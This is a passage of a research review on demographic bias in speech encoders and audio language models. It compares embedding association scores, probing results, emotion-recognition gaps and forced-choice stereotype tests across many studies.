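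General loss of information can't be the whole explanation, because distillation causes even more errors and raises the scores for accent and sex. In MelHuBERT, moderate row pruning raises the error rate only from 8.2% to 8.8%, yet the scores for age and accent fall below zero. They fall early in pruning, when most of the network is still in place, and rise again with further pruning. The extra training during pruning may have changed the scores more than the removal did. Training an encoder for the same number of extra steps without removing anything would test this.

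Phoneme errors are also the wrong measure here, because recognizing speech sounds requires little information about emotion. An encoder that could no longer distinguish happy from angry speech would be useless for emotion recognition, and a low d would not show that it was fair. A drop in d after pruning is better evidence of fairness if the encoder still separates pleasant from unpleasant recordings as well as before.

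A low score doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared how Whisper represents seven speaking styles. Every pair of styles scored between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 32 encoder layers on a standard measure of similarity between sets of embeddings, where 1 means identical. Yet a simple classifier could identify the style from the embeddings with about 51% accuracy in the first layer and 83% in the last, where guessing would give 14%. This similarity measure is different from d, but the same probably applies to d. A system built on an encoder can learn to use small differences that barely affect overall similarity.

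Deliberately removing demographic information from a speech model can make it worse at its task. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) penalized a speaker recognition model during training if a classifier could predict the speaker's sex, age or accent from its embeddings. Under the strongest penalty, a classifier's accuracy for sex fell from about 90% to 67%. The model's error rate at deciding whether two recordings came from the same person was 40%, compared with 24% under the weakest penalty and 50% for guessing.

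### What each layer represents

If simple acoustic properties such as pitch produced the associations, the early layers of an encoder should already show them. Researchers test what information a layer contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the speaker from that layer's embeddings.

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 encoders with 212,400 recordings. They averaged each layer's vectors over time, as SpEAT does. Probes predicted the speaker's sex with about 99% accuracy. Pitch was easiest to predict from the first few layers in every encoder, and emotion from middle or later ones, though accuracy for emotion varied little between layers. Emotion accuracy peaked at 92% to 96%, but at least 84% of the recordings in the collection were labelled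 neutral, so a probe that always answered "neutral" would do nearly as well.

When Slaughter and colleagues tested single layers, only 52% of the scores from the first layer matched the direction of bias found in humans, compared with 92% from the median layer. The human-like pattern is weakest near the layers where pitch is easiest to read and strongest in the middle of the network, which counts against a purely acoustic explanation. But the percentages combine all six group comparisons, so the pattern for sex alone might look different.

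Other evidence also suggests that pitch matters to how speech models represent a speaker's sex. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) looked for the directions in which time-averaged embeddings vary most. In the sixth layer of WavLM Large, the main direction tracks both pitch and the speaker's sex. When they shifted embeddings along it and converted the result back into sound, the average pitch moved between 100 and 300 hertz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels.

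If happy speech is higher-pitched than sad or angry speech, it should lie further along this direction, on the same side as women's voices. Women would then get a positive score without any co-occurrence in the training audio. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues did not study emotional speech, so this last step is a guess. Removing the direction from all embeddings and recalculating d would test this guess.

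The second direction tracks loudness and speaking rate, which might play a similar role for groups that speak more slowly. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calculates an accent direction in each layer from the average difference between accented and standard speech, to reduce recognition errors. Comparing the accent direction with the direction from unpleasant to pleasant speech would show how much they overlap.

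Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2025), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, tested versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM on two collections of voice commands, with 170,000 and 26,500 recordings. Their first probes memorized individual speakers, so they redesigned the probes to ignore speaker identity and tested them on new people. Sex was easy to predict throughout the network. Age, dialect and native-speaker status were harder to predict, and accuracy rose until just before the middle of the network. Ethnicity was slightly predictable from some encoders and not at all from others.

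Further training for transcription made sex and age harder to predict from the later layers but left dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status about as easy as before. Herron and colleagues suggest that differences in pronunciation and phrasing help with transcription, while pitch does not. If pleasant and unpleasant associations follow the same pattern, encoders trained on transcripts, such as Whisper's, should have weaker associations with age and sex than with accent in their last layers.

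### Errors and associations are different problems

Encoders also represent some groups' speech less accurately than others', and the same groups may end up further from pleasant speech. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* provides a way to check. The team trained a simple transcription model and a simple speaker identification model on each layer of eight encoders, using recordings of 1,038 speakers. They also trained the transcription models on a second collection of 593 speakers.

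Differences between groups appeared from the first layers. Transcription errors were most common for speech from children and non-native speakers, and the gaps between groups grew in the layers with the best overall accuracy. In speaker identification, the gaps were smallest in the most accurate layers. Further training for transcription reduced errors but barely changed the gaps.

These gaps do not match the SpEAT results. Speakers aged 42 and over had the fewest errors in both tasks, although SpEAT places old voices further from pleasant speech than young ones. Women had more speaker identification errors than men, but SpEAT places women's voices closer to pleasant speech. Transcription errors and association scores agree in direction only for non-native speakers.

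Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, offer a possible reason. They asked whether an encoder shifts the embeddings of a group's speech sounds to a different place or scatters them more widely. If it shifted them, a phoneme classifier trained only on that group should recognize the group's speech much better than one trained on everybody. They tested six encoders with 951 speakers and found little or no benefit in most cases, and children gained nothing from a classifier trained on children. But the embeddings of children, African American speakers and non-native speakers were more scattered. In the best layers, the gap in phoneme accuracy was 4% to 8% between dialects and below 1% between the sexes.

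Scatter in a model's representations of a group's speech makes that speech harder to transcribe, but does not by itself move it closer to unpleasant speech. A SpEAT association requires a consistent shift toward either pleasant or unpleasant speech. Fixing recognition errors may therefore leave the associations unchanged.

One result from the error study bears on co-occurrence. An encoder trained only on French produced the same pattern of errors for native and non-native English speakers as encoders trained on English. The transcription models were trained on English recordings, but those recordings covered the groups evenly. Some group differences evidently arise without any exposure to the groups in pre-training. Running SpEAT on the French encoder would take little work. If it favoured American over Korean accents in English, the tone of American speakers in the training audio could not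 be the reason.

### The missing experiment

On balance, the evidence suggests that the associations come from acoustic similarities that training makes more prominent. The evidence is strongest for sex, because MFCCs already show the association and, in at least one encoder, pitch and sex vary along the same main direction. Simple acoustic measurements show little association for accent, but they omit pauses and pace, which might make careful non-native speech resemble sad speech. The evidence on age is too inconsistent to favour any explanation. No published study compares encoders with simple measurements for race or disability.

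Co-occurrence remains a possible explanation for all of these groups, because nobody appears to have tested it. In the closest attempt, *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) trained two kinds of small encoder on 100-hour sets of audiobooks. They used seven ratios of male to female speech, from all female to all male, and drew at least three random samples for each. The ratio had little effect on emotion recognition. On other tasks, training on only one sex mostly caused modest losses, and including 10% to 20% of speech from the other sex largely removed them.

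The hypothesis concerns how cheerful each sex sounded, but Meng and colleagues changed how much each sex spoke. They also measured task accuracy instead of running an association test. *EMO-Debias* (2025) creates ratios between the sexes as extreme as 1 to 20, taking the distribution of emotions into account, but it does so only in the data for training emotion recognizers and keeps the underlying encoder fixed.

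A direct test would be to train encoders from scratch on the same speakers in different moods. One training set would contain the most cheerful recordings of each woman and the least cheerful of each man, a second would reverse this, and a third would balance them. Ranking each speaker's recordings only against each other would avoid relying on an emotion recognizer that rates women as happier. If d for women over men changed sign between the first two sets, co-occurrence would be a cause. If d stayed the same, the resemblance in sound would be the better explanation. The experiment would not need much computing power, since the encoders in the Taiwanese study had as few as 16 million parameters and still produced clear associations. Training from several random starts on each set would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

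## Whether the associations reach the output of speech systems

An association inside an encoder affects people mainly when it changes the output of a system built on that encoder. Slaughter and colleagues chose to examine speech emotion recognition (SER) because its output is itself an emotion or a valence score. They mention two proposed uses in which a skewed score could cause harm. Translation software that considers the speaker's emotion might render one group's speech as angry more often, and a mental health diagnostic tool might classify one group as sad more often.

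Two studies have tested whether the associations affect emotion recognition. Slaughter and colleagues found that they do, while Lin and colleagues found in *Emo-bias* that they barely influence it. The two teams measured different things, and both measurements have problems.

### Predicting valence from the encoders

Slaughter and colleagues trained a small model on top of each of their 16 encoders to predict how pleasant a recording sounds. They trained it on all 1,800 of Morgan's recordings, using the listeners' ratings as the correct answers. The small model takes a learned weighted average of the encoder's layers, reduces each vector to 256 numbers, averages the vectors over time and converts the result into a single valence score. The team trained three versions per encoder, each with a different learning rate, and used the predictions of all three.

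The models then predicted the valence of the target recordings from the six group comparisons, and the team calculated Cohen's d between the two groups' predictions. In 66 of the 96 tests (69%), the group with the more pleasant association in SpEAT also had the higher predicted valence. The average difference in predicted valence was in the same direction as the average SpEAT score in every comparison except human against synthetic voices.

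One advantage of training on Morgan is that its actors are all young Americans, so the predictors could not learn from them how cheerful the voices of old people or Korean speakers usually sound. Any gap for those groups must therefore come from the encoder or the target recordings.

However, the predictor and SpEAT are closely related. Every step in the predictor, as Slaughter and colleagues describe it, is linear, so the whole model reduces to

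predicted valence = r(w) · v + constant

where r(w) is the recording's vector after averaging over time and layers, and v is a direction that the model learns from Morgan's ratings. SpEAT has nearly the same form, with the direction from the unpleasant to the pleasant recordings in place of v, so both methods measure how far a voice lies along a direction that the same six actors define.

The two directions can still differ. SpEAT takes the plain difference between two averages, whereas training can give less weight to features that vary for reasons unrelated to pleasantness. The layer weights also differ. These differences produced 30 disagreements in 96 tests, which is a lot for two such similar measurements. A system with a more complex design or other training data could easily differ even more from SpEAT.

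### Is 69% more than chance?

The 50% that a coin toss would give is the wrong baseline for the 69% agreement in the tests. Of the 96 SpEAT scores, 79 (82%) favour the group that people favour. If most of the predictions do too, the scores and predictions will often agree even if they are statistically independent.

If 75% of the predictions favoured the group that people favour, two unrelated lists would both favour that group in about 62% of the tests (0.82 × 0.75) and both favour the other group in about 4% (0.18 × 0.25). They would therefore agree by chance in 66% of the tests, only slightly below the observed 69%.

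Slaughter and colleagues do not publish how many of the predictions are positive, but the number must be between 49 and 83, given the 79 positive SpEAT scores and 66 agreements they report. The table shows what four values in that range would imply.

| Positive predictions, out of 96 | Agreements expected by chance | Agreements observed | Negative SpEAT scores with a negative prediction, out of 17 |
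|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 66 | 17 |
| 61 | 56 | 66 | 11 |
| 73 | 64 | 66 | 5 |
| 83 | 71 | 66 | 0 |

If 49 predictions were positive, SpEAT would be quite informative, and all 17 of its negative scores would match a negative prediction. If 77 or more were positive, the agreement would be worse than chance. The average gap in predictions was evidently positive in most comparisons, which makes the first row less likely but does not show which of the other rows is closest.

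A second, even simpler baseline is to ignore the encoders and always guess that the predictor will favour the group people favour. Because 73 predictions were positive, this guess would be right 73 times, more often than SpEAT.

Like the encoder scores, the 96 tests are far from independent. A more informative analysis would test whether, within one comparison, the encoders with the highest SpEAT scores also give the largest gaps in predicted valence, which the 66 agreements do not show.

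### Gaps in accuracy

Lin and colleagues asked nearly this question about women and men. For each of six emotion datasets, they trained one recognizer for each of 15 encoders and one for FBANK, a traditional representation of sound as the energy in a series of frequency bands. This made 96 recognizers. Each has three convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring moments of the recording, then a step that learns how much weight to give each moment, and then two linear layers. It outputs a probability for each emotion and can assign several emotions to one recording.

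They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For happiness, precision is the share of recordings labelled happy that really are happy, and recall is the share of happy recordings that the recognizer labels happy. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A recognizer with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.55.

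For each emotion, the gender gap is the F1 for women minus the F1 for men. Lin and colleagues calculated the valence gap by adding the gaps for positive emotions and subtracting the gaps for negative ones. For example, one recognizer was built on WavLM and trained on MSP-IMPROV, a set of acted English conversations. Its F1 was higher for women by 2.6 points on happiness, 1.7 on anger and 8.4 on sadness, so its valence gap was 2.6 − 1.7 − 8.4, or −7.5.

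The recognizer was better at recognizing all three emotions in women, and the result is negative only because the dataset has two negative emotions and one positive one. It does not mean that the recognizer tended to classify women's speech as unhappy. The measure mixes a difference in valence with a general difference in accuracy, so it is hard to compare with SpEAT.

Lin and colleagues then correlated the valence gaps with the encoders' SpEAT scores. They also correlated the gap for each emotion with how much more common that emotion was among women than among men in the training data. The table gives the SpEAT correlations with Morgan's recordings as valence sets and the range of the training-data correlations over all 16 representations.

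| Dataset | Emotions | Correlation with SpEAT, plain average over layers | Correlation with SpEAT, learned layer weights | Correlation with emotion balance in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast (Mandarin podcasts) | 8 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| CREMA-D (acted English) | 6 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.96 |
| IEMOCAP (acted English) | 9 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.41 to 0.94 |
| MSP-IMPROV (acted English) | 4 | −0.56 | −0.58 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
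| NNIME (acted Mandarin) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.73 |
| MSP-Podcast (English podcasts) | 8 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 to 0.48 |

The SpEAT correlations range from −0.58 to 0.56 with no consistent pattern. On the Mandarin podcasts, WavLM had a high SpEAT score of 1.43 but a valence gap of only 10.7 points, while the Modified CPC encoder had a much lower score of 0.53 and a gap of 41 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the encoders' associations hardly carry over to emotion recognition.

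With 15 encoders, though, each correlation is very uncertain. A measured value of 0.44 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was strong, roughly 0.67 or more. It could have missed a moderate correlation that would still make SpEAT somewhat useful.

### What the training data explains

The correlations with the training data are positive in every dataset and for every representation. A plausible explanation is that if the women in a dataset are happy more often than the men, a recognizer can improve its accuracy by treating a female voice as a hint of happiness. It will then find more of the happy women and miss more of the happy men.

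Some of the evidence for this route is strong. BIIC-Podcast and MSP-Podcast have the same eight emotion categories, but on the Mandarin podcasts the F1 for happiness was about 29 points higher for women and the F1 for neutral speech about 25 points lower, whereas on the English ones both gaps were small. The pattern hardly changed from one encoder to another. On the Mandarin podcasts, even the recognizer trained on FBANK, which involves no pre-training, had a valence gap of 36 points, more than with most of the encoders. A gap that appears without an encoder cannot depend on what an encoder has learned. (On NNIME, by contrast, FBANK's gap of 5.4 was smaller than with most encoders, and Lin and colleagues attribute its small accuracy gaps overall to its poor performance.)

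However, part of the relationship is arithmetic, because F1 depends on how common an emotion is. A recognizer might find 60% of happy recordings and wrongly label 20% of the others as happy, whoever is speaking. If 50 of one group's 100 recordings are happy, it finds 30 and adds 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.67. If 20 of another group's 100 recordings are happy, it finds 12 and adds 16 false ones, for an F1 of 0.50. The gap is 17 points even though the recognizer has the same error rates for both groups. If the test recordings have the same imbalance as the training recordings, which is likely within one dataset, some correlation will appear automatically.

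The highest values also come from datasets with few emotions. MSP-IMPROV has four, so each of its correlations is calculated from four points and must reach about 0.95 to be significant.

The training-data correlation compares emotions within one recognizer, while the SpEAT correlation compares encoders within one dataset, so the two sets of correlations do not compete directly. The training data accounts well for which emotions show a gender gap. Because it is the same for every encoder within a dataset, it cannot explain on its own why one encoder gives a larger gap than another, and that question remains open.

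The training data is still the more practical place for developers to intervene. *CO-VADA* (2025) does this with voice conversion, which changes who seems to be speaking. It takes the emotional content of a recording that fits the bias in the data and puts it in the voice of a speaker from a recording that contradicts that bias. This weakens the link between speaker and emotion.

### How both results can hold

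The most important difference between the studies is that Slaughter and colleagues measured a shift in predictions, whereas Lin and colleagues measured a gap in accuracy. A recognizer can shift without any change in F1. Consider 100 recordings of women, half of them happy, and two recognizers:

| | Labelled happy | Correctly | Wrongly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer without a shift | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
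| Recognizer shifted towards "happy" | 70 | 42 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The shifted recognizer labels 70 women as happy instead of 50, the kind of effect SpEAT might predict. Recall rises and precision falls by amounts that cancel out, so comparing F1 scores would show no difference. Publishing the share of women and men each recognizer labels with each emotion would reveal such shifts.

The studies also differ in whether they count matching signs or compute a correlation, and the two methods can give different results. All 15 encoders in *Emo-bias* have positive SpEAT scores for women over men. If every recognizer also rated women as happier, but by amounts unrelated to those scores, the signs would always match but the correlation would be near zero. Lin and colleagues make this point when explaining why their result differs.

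Counting signs would still not support the SpEAT result on these data, because the outcome would depend on the dataset. All 15 encoders gave a negative valence gap on MSP-IMPROV, so none of the signs would agree with it, but nearly all would on the Mandarin podcasts.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that the size of the training sets matters. The earlier experiment used 1,800 recordings, while each of their recognizers used at least 4,000. Their suggestion is plausible, since a model trained on less data may rely more on the encoder's existing geometry. But they did not vary the size of the training sets, which also differ in speakers, languages and emotions.

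A further difference is that Slaughter and colleagues used Morgan's recordings twice, as the valence sets for SpEAT and as training data for the predictors. Research on text shows why this could matter. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of gender bias in a language model's representations that had correlated strongly with bias in the finished task. The earlier experiment had used the same dataset for both measurements. When the team calculated the representation measure on a different dataset, the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

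*Emo-bias* contains a partial check of whether shared recordings explain the disagreement in speech. Three of its valence sets come from datasets that Lin and colleagues also used for training. When the valence set and the training data came from the same dataset, the correlations were −0.22 for NNIME, −0.31 for MSP-IMPROV and −0.32 for MSP-Podcast. Sharing a dataset is evidently not enough to make SpEAT predict gaps in F1. It could still make SpEAT agree with shifts in predicted valence, which are mathematically much more closely related to it.

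Neither study contradicts the other's data. A fair test would be to train valence predictors on speech from a dataset unrelated to the valence sets, apply them to matched recordings of each group, and correlate the size of the predicted shift with d across encoders, separately for each group comparison. Human ratings of the same recordings would show whether a predicted difference in tone was real, and a predictor without an encoder would show how much of the shift comes from the sound alone.

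### The same question in text models

Researchers working on text had a similar disagreement some years earlier. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two methods to make word embeddings more or less biased, then trained a new system on each version. The tasks were coreference resolution, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to, and detecting hate speech in posts. If WEAT scores were a good guide, systems trained on embeddings with more biased scores should have been more biased too.

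Bias measured in word embeddings mostly did not correlate with bias in the applications that used them. The clearest relationship was a moderate one for coreference with word2vec embeddings, and it disappeared with fastText, the other kind tested. For hate speech detection in English and Spanish, no relationship held up across conditions. The researchers advised developers to measure bias in the finished application.

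Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that WEAT and the coreference test were mismatched. The WEAT word lists covered careers and families, mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test covered jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao therefore took the WEAT words from the coreference test data and repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the embeddings. The table shows the correlations between WEAT and the gap in F1 across both kinds of embedding.

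| Task | Original WEAT word lists | Words taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, harder sentences | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, sentences with grammatical clues | −0.20 to −0.09 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, posts about men and women | −0.12 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, posts in white and African American English | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.23 to −0.04 |

Matching the words turned almost no correlation into a very strong one for coreference but changed little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao point out that the hate speech result is partly to be expected with F1 because, as in the example of the two recognizers, a stronger association between a group and hateful words should move precision and recall in opposite directions. But the precision and recall gaps did not follow the expected pattern either. Katô and Miyao suspect that the tasks differ more fundamentally,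 because linking a pronoun to a job depends directly on the words involved, whereas a post can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

WEAT is not a substitute for testing the system, even where the correlations are strong. Katô and Miyao found an F1 gap of around 0.1 in coreference when the WEAT score was zero.

By this standard, Slaughter and colleagues chose a well-matched task, because both SpEAT and the task involve valence. The accuracy gap that Lin and colleagues measured is a poorer match for SpEAT, so a weak correlation is less surprising there.

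Two biases can also correlate because they share a cause. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model. They trained it further to identify people's occupations, using more than 400,000 online biographies across 28 occupations, and separately to detect toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Bias in the pre-trained model correlated with bias in the finished classifier at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for comments.

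They then removed bias from the pre-trained model's word embeddings, added random noise, or skipped pre-training altogether. In most cases, the classifiers' biases barely changed. For instance, however strong the correction, the occupation classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". Most of the original correlation came from stereotypes that appear in both the pre-training text and the data for the task. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct identifications for women to those for men, while the pre-trained model's bias had a far smaller effect.

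When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of biographies with each pronoun in the task's data, the pre-trained model's biases as a classifier stayed almost the same. They suggest that the counts are only a proxy for bias in the data, because balancing them does not change how the remaining biographies describe women and men. If the same holds for speech, training on equal numbers of happy women and happy men might not remove the gaps that Lin and colleagues found.

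None of the speech studies discussed here includes a comparable intervention. The compressed encoders in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* could provide one, since pruning changed their SpEAT scores by known amounts. Training the same emotion recognizer on each version would show whether its predictions change too. The speech experiments should also favour transfer more than that of Steed and colleagues, because they train a small model on the encoder's embeddings instead of retraining the whole network, so training for the task can overwrite less of what the encoder learned.

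Later results for text models fit this reading. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) examined language models adapted through instructions alone, which leaves their parameters unchanged. The correlation between bias before and after adaptation was at least 0.94 for gender in coreference. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. Transfer thus seems to depend on how much of the original model adaptation preserves and how closely the two measures match. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a growing tendency to treat bias as a set of context-dependent measurements, and the mixed results for text support this approach.

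Model quality is another possible common cause. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) found that association scores in image-and-text models often correlate with how well the models perform, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. These correlations are with performance rather than biased output. But if the pattern holds for speech, encoders that represent emotion well could have both higher SpEAT scores and more pronounced predictions, and an analysis across encoders would need to account for model quality.

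### Moving a voice towards another group

Correlations cannot show whether a system uses the group information in its encoder. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) intervened on the embeddings directly, though for speech recognition rather than emotion recognition. They tested whether making one group's embeddings resemble another's would reduce transcription errors, using Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on Common Voice and the Speech Accent Archive.

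The first step was to train probes to predict each speaker's group. On Common Voice, the average F1 in the best layer was 0.92 to 0.94 for sex, where guessing would give 0.50. It was 0.54 to 0.70 for five accents and 0.35 to 0.40 for five age groups, where guessing would give about 0.2 in both cases. All three encoders therefore contain information about the groups that probes can extract.

Next they calculated a direction from a group with more errors to one with fewer, using either the difference between the groups' average embeddings or the weights of a probe. During transcription, they added this direction at one layer for every moment of a recording and left the rest of the system unchanged. After a broad search, they selected 22 settings and examined them more closely.

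| System and shift | Clips classified as the other group, before | Clips classified as the other group, after | Change in word error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | 8.09% | 99.87% | +0.12 |
| Whisper, male to female | 5.52% | 99.87% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT, teenagers to people in their forties | 17.87% | 98.48% | −0.44 |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English native speakers | 2.78% | 47.22% | −0.68 |

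With wav2vec 2.0, the probe in the next layer classified almost every man's recording as a woman's, yet the share of wrong words rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the shift reduced errors. The largest reduction in any of the 22 settings was 0.68 points, for the Spanish speakers, whose recordings shifted the least in the table. It closed only a small part of an 8.7-point gap and is based on 36 recordings.

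One explanation is that later layers undo the shift. In wav2vec 2.0, the final layer's probe classified 40.6% of the men's recordings as women's, compared with 39.7% without the intervention. But in Whisper the shift persisted to the last layer of the encoder, where the share was still 96.5%, and errors fell by only a quarter of a point. The part of the system that produces the words apparently makes little use of the direction the probe uses.

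Bourrel and colleagues chose the 22 settings partly because they had looked promising in the search, which makes the successes look better than they are. Even so, only nine showed a reduction clearly distinguishable from zero. The results were not systematically compared with shifts in random directions, so even those nine reductions may have little to do with the group information. The method also could not be used in a product, because it requires knowing each speaker's group in advance.

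An emotion recognizer might respond quite differently. In a linear valence predictor like that of Slaughter and colleagues, adding a fixed vector to the input embeddings changes the output by a fixed amount, which depends on how far the vector points along the direction v. Shifting the embeddings of men's recordings towards those of women's would therefore show how much of the gap in predicted valence follows the direction that separates the sexes. If the gap closed, that would mean something about a female voice raises predicted valence, whereas a gap that remained would be due to other differences between the recordings.

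## Testing the answers of speech language models

A speech language model takes audio directly and answers in text or speech. Most join a speech encoder to a language model, so the language model receives information about the voice as well as the words. Older voice assistants transcribed the speech first and passed on only the text.

Embedding tests are often impossible for these models because companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models' answers but not to their internal vectors. Researchers can test the answers more directly by playing the model recordings of a man and a woman saying the same sentence and asking which of two words describes each speaker. Because the sentence is the same, its wording cannot explain a difference in the answers.

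### From matched recordings to a log odds ratio

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), Holtermann, Bui and colleagues tested eight models this way. They used 1,370 recordings of everyday speech: 500 from a collection of British accents, 470 from the Speech Accent Archive and 400 synthetic ones. Each recording of a woman has a matching one of a man saying the same words in a similar accent. In the pairs from the Archive, the speakers are at most five years apart in age.

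The model receives one recording at a time, with a question that offers two terms to describe the speaker. Twelve of the pairs are occupations in the same field, one held mostly by men in the United States and the other mostly by women, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". Another 12 are adjectives that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of men and women, such as "logical" and "emotional". With three wordings of the question, each model gives 49,320 answers about occupations and the same number about adjectives.

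Suppose a model chooses between "lawyer" and "legal assistant" for 100 recordings of men and 100 of women, with these made-up results:

| | "Lawyer" | "Legal assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of men | 60 | 40 |
| Recordings of women | 45 | 55 |

The odds of "lawyer" are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the men and 45 to 55, or about 0.82, for the women. Dividing the men's odds by the women's gives an odds ratio of 1.83, and its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is 0.61. In general,

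log odds ratio = ln [(men with male term × women with female term) ÷ (women with male term × men with female term)]

where the male term is the one that fits the stereotype of men. A positive value means that the choices follow the stereotype, and a negative value means that they run against it. At zero, men and women receive the male term equally often.

The ratio cancels any general preference for one of the words. A model that answers "lawyer" for 90 of the men and 90 of the women scores zero. A tendency to pick the first option also cancels, but only if it is equally strong for both groups. *When Voice Matters* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) found that the position of the options biases the multiple-choice answers of speech models, and reports a gender disparity in this bias. Presenting every pair in both orders would reduce the problem.

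Like the embedding score d, the log odds ratio does not show how many answers change. If a model answers "lawyer" for 99 of the men and 98 of the women, the score is 0.70, higher than in the table, although the two groups differ by only one answer.

Pooling can distort the score in the other direction. Holtermann and colleagues add up the counts from all 12 pairs before calculating the ratio. Suppose a model is tested on 100 men and 100 women for each pair. It gives the male term to 90 men and 80 women in one pair, and to 20 men and 10 women in another. Each pair alone has a log odds ratio of 0.81, but the pooled counts give 0.40. A model with strong preferences for particular words can therefore look less biased than it is, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

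### Women's and men's voices

The table gives the results for four of the eight models. In the text version of the test, the model receives a transcript instead of a recording, and the transcript starts with a common male or female name.

| Model | Occupations, voice | Occupations, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
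| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The highest score, 0.63, is close to the one in the made-up example, so it indicates a clear bias, though far from an absolute one. A fifth model, MERaLiON-1, scored 0.08 on both kinds of pair. The other three, Voxtral, LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON-2, showed no significant bias.

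The smallest significant scores are somewhat doubtful because the significance test treats all 49,320 answers as independent, although each recording contributes 36 of them. A score of 0.05 might not be significant in a test that accounted for this, though a score of 0.63 almost certainly would be.

Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies bias compared with text. On average over the four models, the score rises by 0.14 for occupations and 0.11 for adjectives. (Their text swaps these two averages.) For GPT-4o Audio, however, the occupation score is more than four times higher for names than for voices. The comparison also depends on how strongly each cue signals gender. A name at the start of a transcript is easy to ignore, so a lower score for text may partly mean that the model made less use of the name.

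Models that were better at identifying a speaker's gender tended to be more biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time, while Voxtral was close to chance at 53.5%. This link makes sense, since a model cannot apply a gender stereotype to a voice without picking up some cue to gender. But the comparison covers only seven models, because GPT-4o Audio declined to state any speaker's gender.

A later experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) removed gender information from the encoders of three models. They attached a small classifier to predict the speaker's gender from each encoder's output, and trained the encoder to make the classifier fail. At the same time, they trained each model on ordinary audio tasks to preserve its other abilities. They then repeated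 the forced-choice test.

| Model | Gender identified correctly, before | After | Log odds ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% | 46.0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% | 54.5% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4% | 50.8% | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The bias fell in all three models, which supports the idea that it depends on gender cues. It fell least in Nemotron, where the removal of those cues was also the least complete. Nemotron refused to answer for 37% of the recordings but was right for 81% of the rest.

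Before the change, a model's accuracy at recognizing gender was not enough to predict the size of its bias. Qwen3-Omni identified almost every speaker's gender correctly and was less biased than Qwen2-Audio, which made many mistakes. Al Ali and colleagues also tried to remove the stereotypes while preserving gender recognition. In the two models that recognized gender best, this lowered the log odds ratio only slightly, to 0.22 and 0.21.

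### What pitch contributes

To find out which features of a voice affect the answers, Holtermann and colleagues sorted their recordings into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-stereotyped occupation for 50% of the lowest voices and 68% of the highest. All eight models chose female-stereotyped answers more often for higher voices, including the three with no significant gender bias. With Voxtral, for example, the share of female-stereotyped adjectives rose from 50.5% to 54.6%. A model's answers can therefore depend on the voice even when its log odds ratio is near zero.

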